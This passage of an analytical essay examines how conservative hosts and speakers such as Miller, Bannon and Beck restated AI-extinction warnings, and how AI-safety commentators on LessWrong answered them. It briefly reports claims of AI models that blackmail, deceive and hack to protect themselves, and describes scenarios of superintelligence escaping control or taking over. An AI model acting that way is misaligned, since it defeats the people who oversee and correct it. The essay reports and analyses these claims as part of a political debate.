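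These four harms give listeners different reasons to support a ban on superintelligence. Students already cheat with AI and people already have artificial girlfriends, so a ban on more powerful systems would not stop either. The complaint about tutors depends on who trains them, so a company could answer it by building a tutor that teaches the catechism. A listener persuaded only by Miller's argument about education might be content with a conservative superintelligence. Only the argument about work both depends on machines that outperform people at nearly everything and applies regardless of their makers' politics.

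### Traitors and apostates

Miller wanted all development of superintelligence shut down, everywhere and at once, through strict regulations and treaties that governments would enforce aggressively. He also wanted people to call superintelligence evil and to shun anyone trying to build it. He said the public should treat developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith", as well as betrayers of the species and threats to children.

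On LessWrong, the writer Kaj Sotala asked Miller how his harsh language could build a coalition when it also condemned many people in AI safety. Miller replied that laws and treaties would not be enough and that moral stigma is the main social power that opponents of AI have. He saw no chance that technical safety research would slow anything down, and thought companies often used it to look responsible.

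Tegmark had also relied on stigma when he told Beck how the world gave up human cloning, but he described people shunning a practice, while Miller wants them to shun a profession. Some of the most persuasive witnesses for Miller's side have come from that profession. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he believed it was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work and did not resign, said Coxon was correct. Stigma might push more people to leave as Coxon did, but it might equally lead those who stay, like Hubinger, to keep quiet in front of outsiders who regard them as traitors.

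The magazine's own case for restraint shows that an appeal to conservative values does not need to name an enemy. The magazine argues that conservatives want to keep their institutions and way of life, so they should be wary of swift and radical change, whatever its source.

Hours after his talk, Miller took the microphone at a panel called "The Need for Heroism" and addressed Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the American military. Sankar had just argued that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism. He described its people as, by and large, "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who wanted mass unemployment and planned a communism based on universal basic income, a state payment to everybody. He said they saw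 humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

Parts of this are unfair. AI companies say they want machines able to do most work, but that is different from wanting people to be out of a job. The bootloader phrase goes back to Elon Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just a bootloader. Sankar was an odd person to confront about globalism, since he had come to a nationalist conference to praise the Founding Fathers.

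The exchange opens the best-known account of the conference, Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, written for the technology site The Verge. (MAGA, from Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", is the usual name for his movement.) Nguyen wrote that Miller had called on populists to wage "a literal holy war" against AI developers. The words "holy war" are hers and do not occur in his text. She had some grounds for the description, since Miller called developers apostates and said that development should end "with extreme prejudice", a phrase best known as a spy's euphemism for killing. But "literal" is wrong, because the means in his text are law, treaties and ostracism.

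The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage, reprinted the opening of the article on 6 September 2025, five days before Miller posted the text of his talk. In between, LessWrong readers argued about the talk based on Nguyen's excerpts, and Miller complained that they were judging something they had neither read nor seen.

### From the conference to *War Room*

Miller judged the talk a success because it brought good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media. He told a reporter that people kept asking him what to read. Later that month he gave a 48-minute interview on *War Room*, more than three times as long as he had at NatCon.

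Miller described that interview as a chance to try out new arguments and metaphors on MAGA conservatives. Afterwards he asked for criticism from members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that gave rise to much of AI safety. He especially wanted to hear from those on the right about which points had worked.

Miller kept the religious appeal but made it gentler. About 12 minutes in, he spoke of having an ambition, "even a prayer", for AI developers. The NatCon text contains nothing like it. Praying for developers is compatible with shunning them, since churches have long done both, but a prayer at least implies that a developer could repent.

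One viewer warned him that this would backfire, because many in the audience would take the prayer literally and might think him a fraud when they learned that he does not practise a religion. Miller answered with the saying that there are no atheists in foxholes. He had considered himself an atheist for decades but now calls himself an agnostic, because he thinks the universe might be a simulation whose programmers would effectively be gods. He also accepts modest genetic selection to make children healthier or cleverer. He uses "transhumanism" to mean the wish to replace humanity with machines, and opposes it in that sense, but he did not explain this distinction to the NatCon audience.

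Miller's moral anger and interest in religion are his own, not just things he told conservatives because they wanted to hear them. He called the development of AGI "frankly evil" in the July interview with Shapira, whose podcast is about extinction and has no particular tie to the right. He raised religious values as a blind spot in AI alignment as early as September 2023, in *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?*, an episode of Clearer Thinking (Greenberg, 2023). His phrase "our faith" is harder to defend, because most people in the room would have understood it to mean a faith he does not hold.

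### Racing off a cliff

Miller expected the audience to ask what would happen if America stopped and China did not. His answer resembles Tegmark's "suicide race", but he put it in terms of game theory, so it can be checked. He said the two countries are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain towards world domination. Once both realise this, he argued, they can easily agree to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat, because secretly building a superintelligence would be suicide.

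Miller said that if both sides stopped, the result would be a "Pareto-optimal equilibrium". That means neither side could do better by changing only its own choice, and no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other.

Suppose two countries each either stop or race, with invented payoffs. If both stop, each gets 3. If one races alone and humanity survives, the racer gets 4 and the other country gets 0. If both race and humanity survives, each gets 1. If humanity does not survive, each gets −100. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives if anyone races, and assume for now that it is the same whether one country races or both do.

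In the first case, both countries have stopped. A country that cheats can expect 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 104*p* − 100. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice only if *p* is above 103/104, or about 0.99. Miller is right on this point, since a government that sees even a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe has no reason to cheat.

If both countries are racing, one that continues can expect 101*p* − 100, while one that stops alone can expect 100*p* − 100, which is *p* less. Racing is therefore also an equilibrium whenever there is any chance of survival. Stopping alone gives up the possible gain without making anyone safer, because the other country's superintelligence is just as likely to kill everyone.

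With a 50 per cent chance of survival, the expected payoffs are these:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | US 3, China 3 | US −50, China −48 |
| **US races** | US −48, China −50 | US −49.5, China −49.5 |

Both countries would much prefer the top left corner, and neither would leave it. But two countries that start in the bottom right can stay there, each waiting for the other to stop. Miller has shown that a treaty could hold once it exists, but it is harder to convince each side that the other will stop.

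The more frightened the governments are, the less trust that takes. With these payoffs and even odds of survival, the United States should stop if it sees at least a 1 per cent chance that China will stop too. If it puts survival at 98 per cent, that threshold rises to about 48 per cent. The threshold also depends on how bad a government thinks losing would be. If Washington rates life under a Chinese superintelligence at −50 instead of 0, then at even odds of survival it would need to see at least a one-in-three chance that China was stopping.

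A payoff of 4 for racing alone also looks too low. The description of *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon, mentions the unprecedented power that superintelligence could give to whoever controlled it. If the payoff is 50 instead, cheating on a treaty becomes worthwhile once the chance of survival exceeds about 69 per cent. By Miller's own estimate, doom is too likely for cheating to be worthwhile, but many people in both governments are more optimistic than he is.

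Miller's case is stronger if we assume that having fewer racers reduces corner-cutting, because a country that drops out then makes survival a little more likely. If the chance of survival starts at 50 per cent, raising it to 51 is enough to make stopping alone better than racing, and the bad equilibrium disappears. But Miller can't easily use this point, because he told NatCon that an American superintelligence would be as ruinous as a Chinese one. If any superintelligence is certain to be fatal, one country's withdrawal doesn't make survival more likely.

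Miller's case therefore depends heavily on his condition that both powers first realise where the race leads. He said only that "maybe" Xi Jinping could be persuaded. A year later, in September 2026, his own side had not been persuaded. Trump called AI risk a "HOAX", and the White House's main argument against restraint was still the need to beat China, according to The American Conservative.

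## How the hosts restated the warning

Miller's argument about China depends on two governments first accepting that neither could control a superintelligence. Bannon's own argument against the AI companies concerns who has the right to decide, so it doesn't depend on whether anybody could control one. He has also made it outside *War Room*. He closed NatCon with it in September 2025, and in January 2026 he gave an interview to *The Last Invention*, a podcast series about AI.

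### Who decides

A writer for Blaze Media's quarterly magazine quotes the two questions Bannon thinks matter most: "Who controls the country? Who decides what direction we go?" Bannon said the answer is either the "tech bros" or the American people.

Bannon's argument is stronger than the slogan. A handful of companies are building something that several of their own leaders say could kill everyone. If it does, billions of people who never agreed to the risk will die. If it doesn't, the companies' owners will hold unelected power over everyone else, and voters may be unable to take it away. Either way, a few people have decided for everyone, so a listener can oppose the project without settling how likely extinction is. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent, the low end of the range that Miller told NatCon most experts believe. The guests' argument applies only if that 20 per cent chance comes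 true, while Bannon's also applies in the 80 per cent of cases where humanity survives.

Bannon calls the world in those four cases "techno-feudalism", a term that the left-wing Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis popularised for an economy in which the owners of digital platforms collect rent from everybody who has to use them, much as lords did from peasants. The comparison may be too mild for advanced AI. Peasants had some bargaining power because lords needed them to work the land, but people who own machines that can do all the work would not need workers.

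In April 2026, Tristan Harris gave Megyn Kelly's audience the economic reasoning behind Bannon's view. According to the episode summary in StationLM's *James Comey and Violent Threats Against Trump* (2026), he warned that mass unemployment could strip workers of political power before they had time to organise. He also compared countries that come to live off AI with countries that live off oil, whose rulers can neglect the population because they don't depend on it for income. This is one of the better arguments for Bannon's view, though Harris made it as a guest on a show that falls just outside the nationalist group.

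The claim that nobody voted for any of this is the weakest step, because Americans elected Trump and his administration chose light regulation. Bannon half concedes this in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025), a clip from *War Room* of 6 November 2025, when he says of the AI industry that "this is what we made the bet on for the economy". His "we" seems to include the government his movement helped to elect. He could reply that Trump had no mandate for light regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, told Salon in mid-2025 that Trump had not run on a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was in his budget bill at the time. The same article cites a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats worried that regulation of AI would not go far enough. That is decent evidence that the policy was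 unpopular, but an elected government still chose it, which makes it different from a coup by engineers.

The October statement includes a condition about scientific agreement, which addresses Tegmark's fear, and one about public support, which addresses Bannon's. Bannon could sign it in good faith even if he cared only about public consent.

Allen also describes how people could lose control without an AI disobeying them. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, he discussed "decision compression" on an episode of Bannon's War Room. This is the use of military software to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. An officer may still approve every strike, but approval means little if there are only seconds to think. On the same episode, Allen talked about a "human-first" political movement, for which he is now an organiser.

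Beck's argument is mainly about speed. When Musk's company xAI released the model Grok 4 in July 2025, Beck told his audience that this was no typical launch and that "this is the last year that we have before things get really weird", according to Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). Many on the right admire Musk, so Beck's warning was not simply partisan. If he was right about the pace, companies would be settling questions about AI faster than Congress could hold hearings on them. His warning did reach Congress, since the article is among the documents of a House hearing held a week after the launch.

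### Guest and host side by side

The table sets each guest's argument beside what the host, or the host's publisher, said about the same subject. It includes Kelly's show for comparison. A dash means the remark or summary contains no remedy.

| Occasion | Speaker | Who causes the harm | How | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck's programme, late 2025 | Tegmark | AI companies and their lobbyists | People lose control to a more capable system | Safety standards, public pressure |
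| | Beck | Altman and others who want to meet a God they have made | The same loss of control | Sign the petition |
| Write-up of that interview | Tegmark | The United States and China, if they race | Superintelligence takes power from both | Neither builds it |
| | Blaze Media staff | Altman and other technology billionaires | People merge with machines, or serve one | Public refusal, regulation |
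| NatCon, September 2025 | Miller | AI developers hostile to conservative values | Extinction or, failing that, ruin of work, family and faith | Worldwide ban, stigma |
| | Bannon | Technologists of doubtful loyalty | A downside nobody understands | Take the decision away from them |
| *War Room*, October and November 2025 | Tegmark | Companies that automate their own research | AI improves itself beyond human control | Prohibition on superintelligence |
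| | Bannon | "Boy geniuses" | Incompetent people carry a bet on the whole economy | Stop trusting them |
| *TAC Right Now*, autumn 2025 | Soares | The leading AI companies | Superhuman systems pursue goals nobody chose | International ban |
| | The American Conservative | The same | Machines smarter than any human | — |
| *War Room*, spring 2026 | Allen | Anthropic | It has made a non-human mind that excels at hacking | — |
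| | Bannon | The machine | It taught itself and keeps improving | — |
| Kelly's show, April 2026 | Harris | Companies that must replace labour to repay investors | Unemployment, deceptive models, an arms race | Regulation, treaties |
| | Kelly | Five companies, rival countries, "bad ethical actors" | A growing "monster" | Harris's "real solutions" |

Only some of these pairs come from direct conversations. Beck was talking to Tegmark, and Bannon was talking to Allen, a colleague rather than an outside researcher. Miller and Bannon spoke in different sessions at NatCon, and Bannon's November outburst came 15 days after Tegmark promoted the statement on his show. Those last two comparisons show how far the men's arguments differ, but they can't show that Bannon was paraphrasing anyone.

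In his closing remarks at NatCon, Bannon granted that AI could have tremendous upsides. The LessWrong post *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* quotes him as then telling the audience that they were looking into a "bottomless pit", a downside "that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". Soares, who was about to publish a book on that downside, would agree that nobody understands it but might dispute that nobody can articulate it.

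Then Bannon turned to Silicon Valley. He sneered at its people as "on the spectrum", doubted their dedication to the United States, and said he didn't want them "making decisions for the American people". As evidence, he mentioned technologists who say "we're a network and not really a country". This apparently refers to the "network state", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea that online communities could grow into countries. The crowd applauded.

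Soares argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals. That would apply to patriotic engineers too, so nothing in his argument suggests that a superintelligence would be safer if they built it. But a listener could easily come away thinking it would be.

In the November clip, Bannon used the guests' own vocabulary to describe the executives instead, saying "These people are out of control." He called them completely incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech". In granting that they know their own trade, he gave them more credit than Soares, who complains that they don't know it in the respect that matters most. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative broadcasters, cut part of the passage. What remains is mostly about the economy, so it is better evidence of whom Bannon blames than of what he thinks superintelligence would do.

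### When the companies get what they want

The guests argue that disaster comes from companies trying to build an obedient system and getting one with other aims. The hosts more often describe a disaster in which the companies succeed in building an obedient system. This difference explains much of how the warning changed on air.

Beck restated the warning in religious terms, telling Tegmark that Altman "believes he's creating God" and that many people in Silicon Valley "want to meet God of their creation". A superintelligence would be enormously powerful, so the comparison conveys the stakes quickly. But it also presents an engineering failure as a deliberate sin. If building a god is the offence, building one that behaved perfectly would be just as wrong, and more safety research would only help people commit the offence. Someone who holds that view should want a permanent ban, but the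 ban in the statement Beck signed is conditional.

Tegmark went along with the remark. Blaze Media describes him as equally disturbed by Altman's plans, and its write-up contains no objection from him. He had little reason to object, since the religious version led Beck to ask how to stop it, the question Tegmark had come to answer. Beck's closing warning was close to Tegmark's original one. "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology," he said, and urged his audience to sign. He had changed the motive of the people responsible but kept the rest of the argument, including its condition, mechanism and outcome.

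Bannon had been using religious language for some time before Tegmark came on *War Room*. In mid-2025, according to Salon, he called the heads of the AI companies the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and named Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said they were bringing about the most radical transformation in human history for money, power and "their own efforts for eternal life", and he wanted it stopped. He relied on the executives' own forecasts as evidence of the scale of the change, although he otherwise distrusts them.

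Allen told Salon that Bannon did not mean the horsemen literally. He thought Bannon was much more literal, and more literal than Allen himself would be, in calling transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. The Gospels describe that blasphemy as the one sin God will not forgive. Miller's on-air prayer for developers assumed that they could repent, but Bannon's charge, taken literally, means that a committed transhumanist cannot be forgiven. Salon also notes that Bannon was fighting Musk for influence over Trump at the time and wanted the government to nationalise SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Public ownership would settle who controls a technology, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous if the government owned it.

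Another of Bannon's images fits the guests' argument better. "We are summoning the demon," he says in Blaze Media's magazine, borrowing a phrase that Musk, one of his horsemen, used about AI in 2014. Musk's point was that the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and he can't, which is quite a good short description of misalignment. The magazine's writer still thought the phrase would make Eliezer Yudkowsky uncomfortable. One likely reason is that it suggests a hatred of people, which Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence doesn't require.

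Mass unemployment requires AI that does roughly what its owners ask, because a company will not replace its accountants with a system that ignores instructions. A listener who hears about extinction and unemployment together may take them for a large and a small version of one problem, but a law that solved one might do nothing about the other. Retraining or a tax on AI companies might help displaced workers but would not stop a superintelligence from taking over. Perfectly obedient AI would remove the extinction risk but could put even more people out of work.

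The guests also contributed to this shift. Bannon had long talked about jobs, but Miller gave work more time than any other subject at NatCon, and StationLM's summary of the Harris interview lists the replacement of all human labour first. Harris says that nothing less would justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors have put in. He also told Kelly about models that blackmail, deceive and hack to protect themselves, which is the guests' usual evidence for loss of control. He connects the two subjects by arguing that the race to replace workers makes companies careless about control.

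Blaze Media, more than the host, shifted the warning from extinction to merging with machines. Its staff present Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" as a plan that he and other billionaires are forcing on humanity. In the essay, Altman expected machines to overtake people and offered merging as an escape. He thought humanity would either serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to combine with it successfully. He was answering much the same fear that Tegmark raised in the studio, but the write-up presented his answer as the danger. Miller did something similar at NatCon when he said that AI developers view humanity as a bootloader, which in Altman's essay, at least, is the outcome to avoid.

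Altman's escape and the write-up's other prediction, that people will become slaves to a digital master, both leave somebody alive in some form. Tegmark's phrase in the same passage was "suicide race", which implies that nobody survives. Altman's escape may still be a terrible idea, and a Christian who believes that God made the human body has reasons to reject it even if it passes every safety test.

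Tegmark did steer one exchange back from individual developers to regulation. Beck worried that people like Altman have unlimited money and will keep going whatever anyone says. Tegmark replied with the history of drug regulation and a rule for the whole industry. He didn't say that Beck was wrong about Altman, but a safety standard would apply to every developer, including one who thinks he is making God. Miller's exchanges needed no such correction, because he had already told NatCon that the developers were traitors and apostates. Bannon's complaint about their loyalty was, if anything, milder.

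### How well the hosts understood it

Bannon understood the most important technical claim two years before any of these researchers is known to have appeared on his show. In a May 2023 interview with John-Henry Westen for the Catholic news site LifeSiteNews, he said that artificial general intelligence "can start to actually program itself", which is the idea behind Tegmark's example of ChatGPT-7 building ChatGPT-8. He also said that people now had the means to destroy life many times over, and he called on believers to get involved in politics to prevent it. So he understands the argument about machines even when he chooses to talk about elites instead.

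He was less careful with the details. He told Westen that a test in Switzerland had produced 47,000 potential biological weapons in minutes. He almost certainly meant an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that was preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Its researchers took software designed to avoid toxic drugs and set it to seek toxicity instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. These were chemical weapons, which can't spread from person to person, and the software designed them but didn't make them. LifeSiteNews also wrongly explained the "singularity" as AI becoming self-aware. The word usually refers to runaway self-improvement, and a system could improve itself and kill people without any awareness.

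Allen is more precise. *Episode 5284* of Bannon's War Room, from the spring of 2026, dealt with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill. Allen first called it the ultimate cyber weapon, "at least where we stand right now", then said "a non-human mind that excels at hacking" might be a better description. The second description is closer to Soares, because a mind may pick its own targets, whereas a weapon needs someone to aim it and the only worry is who holds it. Allen also limited the claim to the highest level that human hackers have reached, which is much more restrained than "ultimate".

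Bannon responded, "It taught itself how to do this", and added that it was still working to perfect the skill. The first claim is a reasonable version of Soares's point that developers grow these systems. The second is misleading, because the numbers that make up a finished model stay fixed while people use it and change only if the company trains it again. Unlike at NatCon, Bannon was blaming the machine here rather than people. If Mythos were practising by itself, there would be little for a law to forbid, but Anthropic decides whether to train it further, and a government can tell Anthropic not to.

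The American Conservative kept Soares's culprit and outcome in its one-sentence summary and did not add God or billionaires. It left out the step about bad goals but did not substitute a different argument.

### Disagreement is something else

One way to tell reframing from disagreement is to suppose that the guest is wrong and check whether the host's version still holds. If engineers found a reliable way to make superintelligence obedient, Soares's argument would fail, but Bannon's complaint about unelected rulers would become more urgent, because obedient machines would make those rulers stronger. Bannon is therefore making a separate claim, even when he makes it during an interview about Soares's claim. Beck's closing line to Tegmark would fail along with Tegmark's argument, which suggests that Beck was repeating it faithfully.

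Oren Cass was more straightforward on the American Compass podcast. The episode notes say that he was sceptical and pressed Soares and Yudkowsky on whether meaningful safeguards were possible. Their extinction argument assumes that nobody could correct the machine, and such safeguards would make that assumption false, so Cass was disputing one of the guests' own premises. His listeners could tell which claim was in dispute and who held which side, which is harder when a host agrees warmly and then describes something else.

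## Objections from within AI safety

Oren Cass argued with Soares and Yudkowsky about whether people could control a superintelligence. Miller's critics inside AI safety mostly shared his fear that people could not, and several want superintelligence stopped as much as he does. They objected to how he had asked conservatives for help, and some objected to his asking at all.

The argument began in September 2025, a few days after NatCon, when a user named Remmelt posted excerpts from The Verge's article to LessWrong and to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It picked up again on 11 September, when Miller, who posts on LessWrong as geoffreymiller, published the full text of his talk on both sites. EA Forum readers were fairly friendly. His post there had a net vote score of 93 and nine comments, according to the site's list of his posts. Most of the argument took place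 on LessWrong, the home of the Rationalists, a loose community started by Yudkowsky that did much of the early thinking about AI risk.

### Who should bear the stigma

Kaj Sotala had expected to strongly upvote the post, because he thought appealing to conservatives in their own language was a good idea. He changed his mind partly because Miller had named Rationalists among the people who put their faith in superintelligence instead of religion. He thought sympathetic listeners would then discount the people who had worked hardest on technical safety and governance.

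That would have hurt Miller's own case, because he had cited AI safety experts' estimates of doom to the same audience, and many of those experts are Rationalists. An attendee who believed everything he said about the Rationalist community would have had reason to distrust Soares, who appeared on *War Room* at around the same time and whose co-author founded the community.

Another commenter asked Miller why he had used the word. Miller replied that he had described an overlap between groups, that he considers himself a Rationalist in many ways, and that many Rationalists had done essential work on AI risk. Many others, he said, had taken AI company safety jobs that do nothing to slow the companies down, or had come to see humanity as a stepping stone to something better. The commenter was still baffled. He could see why a speaker might want to signal loyalty to new allies, or preempt a conservative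 who would hold the Rationalists' irreligion against him. But he thought Miller could have picked a different overlap, since many Rationalists and many conservatives want to prevent superintelligence.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the first job was to give the public an accurate picture of the dangers, which means separating real risks from fake ones. Miller asked what people would then do with it. Even if most of the world's eight billion people came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, he thought, waiting for the next election and pressing for regulation and treaties while the companies lobbied against them would help eventually, but too slowly. He thought stigma could work at once, because outsiders can make a developer's job shameful to hold even though they can't take away the salary or shares.

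Habryka also wanted stigma, along with regulation and financial pressure. He wanted the stigma to fall on people responsible for building superintelligence, and he objected to Miller's phrase "anyone associated with" building it, which could include an engineer who works on self-driving cars or someone who studies AI in order to stop it. He accepted that some public disapproval would inevitably fall on the wrong people. Miller called this very reasonable and said he largely agreed. He did not object to narrow AI, and he wished there were better words to distinguish it from attempts to build a "Sand God".

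Their agreement doesn't cover safety researchers employed by AI companies, who are the hardest to classify. Miller dismisses much of these researchers' work as "safety-washing". Under Habryka's rule, a researcher's classification would depend on whether their work helps to build more powerful systems, which is often unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in one respect and also much easier to sell.

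A commenter called Matrice doubted that ostracism would affect AI developers, because they mostly socialise with each other and with people who share their optimism about technology, and could hardly notice losing everybody else's respect. Matrice preferred a boycott, since far more people use the big technology companies' products than know anyone who builds AI. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people were not going to give up Gmail or Windows. Matrice answered that they might if most of humanity expected to die, as in Miller's scenario, because alternatives would appear quickly.

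Matrice's objection is especially awkward for a speech at NatCon. People fear the contempt of those whose good opinion they want, and Miller had described AI developers as secular Bay Area liberals who look down on traditional faith. If he was right, national conservatives are among the people least able to shame them. LessWrong's readers are much better placed to do so, because some of them work at the AI companies, live with people who do, or hire from the same pool. Habryka already agreed with Miller that people building superintelligence should face serious social consequences. Persuading the site's other readers was probably more useful to a strategy of stigma than applause in Washington, and calling Rationalists part of a cult made them harder to persuade.

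Stigma could also change who develops AI. The developers who care most about other people's moral judgement are likely to leave first, and a company might replace them with people who care less. That would be harmful if the company kept working at the same speed, but worthwhile if skilled developers are so scarce that losing them causes a real delay. Miller's argument depends on developers being that scarce, and nobody in the thread offered evidence on whether they are.

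Another commenter defended Miller's moral language. They argued that people who have decided something is evil are harder to talk out of opposing it than people who weigh its estimated risks and benefits, because estimates can always change. They also warned that a campaign against evil can cause harms of its own.

Miller stressed that he was not calling for violence and that stigma is different, but a speaker cannot guarantee that every listener will respect the difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a post about a book is weak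 evidence that the book caused anything. Habryka's narrower target would still have included Altman, since the head of OpenAI is responsible for building advanced AI by any definition.

### Reasons for each side, or enemies for each side

Miller introduced his text by saying that AI should be a human issue and not a partisan one. Sotala pointed out that the talk then treated AI as something that liberals were doing to conservatives. He thought this could backfire in two ways. Liberals might like the idea of an AI that undermines conservatives and decide to build it, and people with no view on AI might support it because they saw that conservatives hated it as a leftist, globalist project.

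Miller answered that each audience needs reasons that fit its values. He said conservatives care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he had talked about unemployment and artificial girlfriends. He would talk to liberals about inequality and a future of AI trillionaires and ordinary people without jobs. He said AI safety doesn't become partisan as long as the arguments appeal about equally to both sides.

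Sotala had no objection to any of that. He objected to the talk's references to enemies, and Miller's answer addressed only the reasons. This matters because a talk to one audience usually reaches others. The organisers put Miller's on YouTube, and The Verge quoted its harshest lines to a readership that is mostly not conservative. Liberals who hear an argument about the dignity of work may find it irrelevant, but they have a reason to switch sides if they hear that "our political enemies" are summoning demons.

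Sotala also thought Miller was wrong to claim that the big AI companies want users to form their most important intimate relationships with AI. He granted that this was at least partly true of Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok had a flirtatious companion feature. But OpenAI had made GPT-5 less flattering and less emotional than its predecessor, and seemed surprised that users had grown attached to the old model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained to refuse sexual role-play. When another commenter brought up Meta, Sotala conceded that the description fitted two big companies. His evidence about OpenAI became weaker a month later, when Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Still, Grok was the clearest example, and because Musk had promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI, it was odd to blame liberals for it.

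Sotala then wrote a version of the marriage passage that he could support. It told conservatives that they might not expect liberals to worry about the sanctity of marriage, but that even liberals were now alarmed by people who form delusional attachments to flattering chatbots and may come to prefer them to the trouble of real relationships. It ended by saying that liberals and conservatives disagree about a lot, "but on this issue, they are with us."

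Sotala's rewrite keeps Miller's topic and the appeal to marriage, and even lets the audience feel a little superior. It presents liberals as surprising witnesses to the danger instead of the culprits. That ought to make the danger more believable, because people trust a warning more when it comes from someone with no reason to agree with them. The rewrite might well have got less applause, and it gives listeners nobody to be angry at, whereas Miller wanted them angry enough to shun developers.

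Another commenter wanted to work with partisan groups on particular bills while always saying that the cause was nonpartisan and that left-wing critics of AI were equally welcome. He pointed out that opposition to chemical and biological weapons has stayed mostly nonpartisan in the United States. That precedent is encouraging, but few American companies profit from nerve gas, so no industry has lobbied one party against the ban.

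### Saying what the audience believes

On the EA Forum, a commenter called David asked whether Miller really opposed transhumanism and atheism, which would be slightly surprising in a professor of evolutionary psychology. David did not admire national conservatism, but he was happy for anyone to warn any audience about AI takeover and mass unemployment. It bothered him that Miller might be pretending to share the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, which he called "a bit disrespectful and manipulative".

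Miller described himself as an agnostic who accepts modest genetic improvement but not the replacement of humanity, which partly answers the charge. He said too many atheists in AI safety had been so dismissive of religion that they could not get their warning across to religious people. He also thought transhumanism had grown too close to the accelerationists who shrug off extinction or welcome it. These are real objections to particular atheists and transhumanists, and he can hold them without believing in God.

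Miller went further than that at NatCon. He told the audience that AI developers had a "god-shaped hole in their souls", although he had been an atheist for decades. He also listed reproductive technology with sexbots and deepfakes as part of a future without real families, but then told David that he did not oppose various kinds of it. An attendee would have assumed that he opposed it, so David's criticism seems right, at least about the impression Miller left.

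A second critic, Tobias, was the viewer who warned Miller that his on-air prayer for developers would backfire. His objection was more practical, and he advised Miller to say openly that he was not a Christian. Tobias thought Miller would probably always be an outsider to the religious right, but that an audience can be fond of an outsider who understands it, as conservatives were for a while of the atheist writer Sam Harris. Miller replied that his years of posts and his followers already made him a credible insider.

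He may be right about his politics, and nobody accused him of faking them. But a person can share an audience's views on immigration without sharing its belief in God, and he would have given up little by following Tobias's advice. Miller's question about how long AI companies would keep paying for a universal welfare state doesn't depend on shared faith. David thought it should work even better on the left, and would if so many people there didn't laugh at the idea that technology companies could build anything impressive.

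### Complicity and unreliable allies

The LessWrong user dr_s raised a more basic objection. Miller had urged readers to care more about AI safety than about "leftist virtue-signaling". dr_s replied that the issue was complicity. He believed that the US government in 2025 was doing several plainly illegal things and getting away with them because its leaders were ignoring the law, and that helping its supporters meant sharing some of the blame.

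He then set that objection aside for the sake of argument, because survival matters more even than liberal democracy. He later added that the alliance could look distasteful to anyone who wasn't fairly desperate, meaning anyone without a high p(doom). But the case for the alliance also depends on how much it would reduce that probability. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent and thinks the alliance would cut it by a fiftieth, the gain is one percentage point. At 5 per cent, the gain is a tenth of a point. If the alliance doesn't reduce the risk at all, even someone with a very high p(doom) gains nothing from it and is still complicit.

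dr_s mainly argued that the support would not last. He thought many of the NatCon speakers' complaints were really about chatbots that disagreed with them politically, which companies could easily fix. Musk had already tried with Grok, and Altman would surely do the same if OpenAI's survival depended on it. Once a leading AI "bends the knee", most of the critics would be satisfied, and the few who were not would have little influence. He also thought loyalty to Trump held the movement together more than any principle did, so much of the support would disappear if Trump decided AI was good. He was happy to work with religious groups, and named the Catholic Church as one he would trust to be consistent about human dignity.

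Miller asked how many MAGA supporters dr_s had actually talked to about AI. dr_s said he was going by the quotations in The Verge's article and how the movement had behaved on other issues. That is thin evidence, but Miller's was not much better. He had spent three days among people who chose to attend a nationalist conference, and another commenter pointed out that Miller was a poor guide to MAGA because he already belonged to the AI safety community. Miller blamed snobbery for the lack of overlap between MAGA and the AI safety community. He said many people on the left assumed that Trump's supporters were too stupid to understand AI safety, and he doubted that Anthropic would hire an open MAGA supporter for its safety team, however capable.

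The Verge's article offers a rough test of the claim about chatbots. A commenter listed about a dozen complaints from it. A politically friendly AI would address some of them, chiefly the suppression of conservative ideas and perhaps part of the perceived attack on Christianity. It would do nothing about mass unemployment, addiction, students who no longer learn to think, or rule by unelected executives, which make up most of the list. However, people may care most about the complaints that are easiest to fix. The prediction about Trump was also late in one respect, since he had already backed enormous data-centre projects when the speakers attacked the industry. According to Axios, Bannon was still openly at odds with the White House over AI in May 2026.

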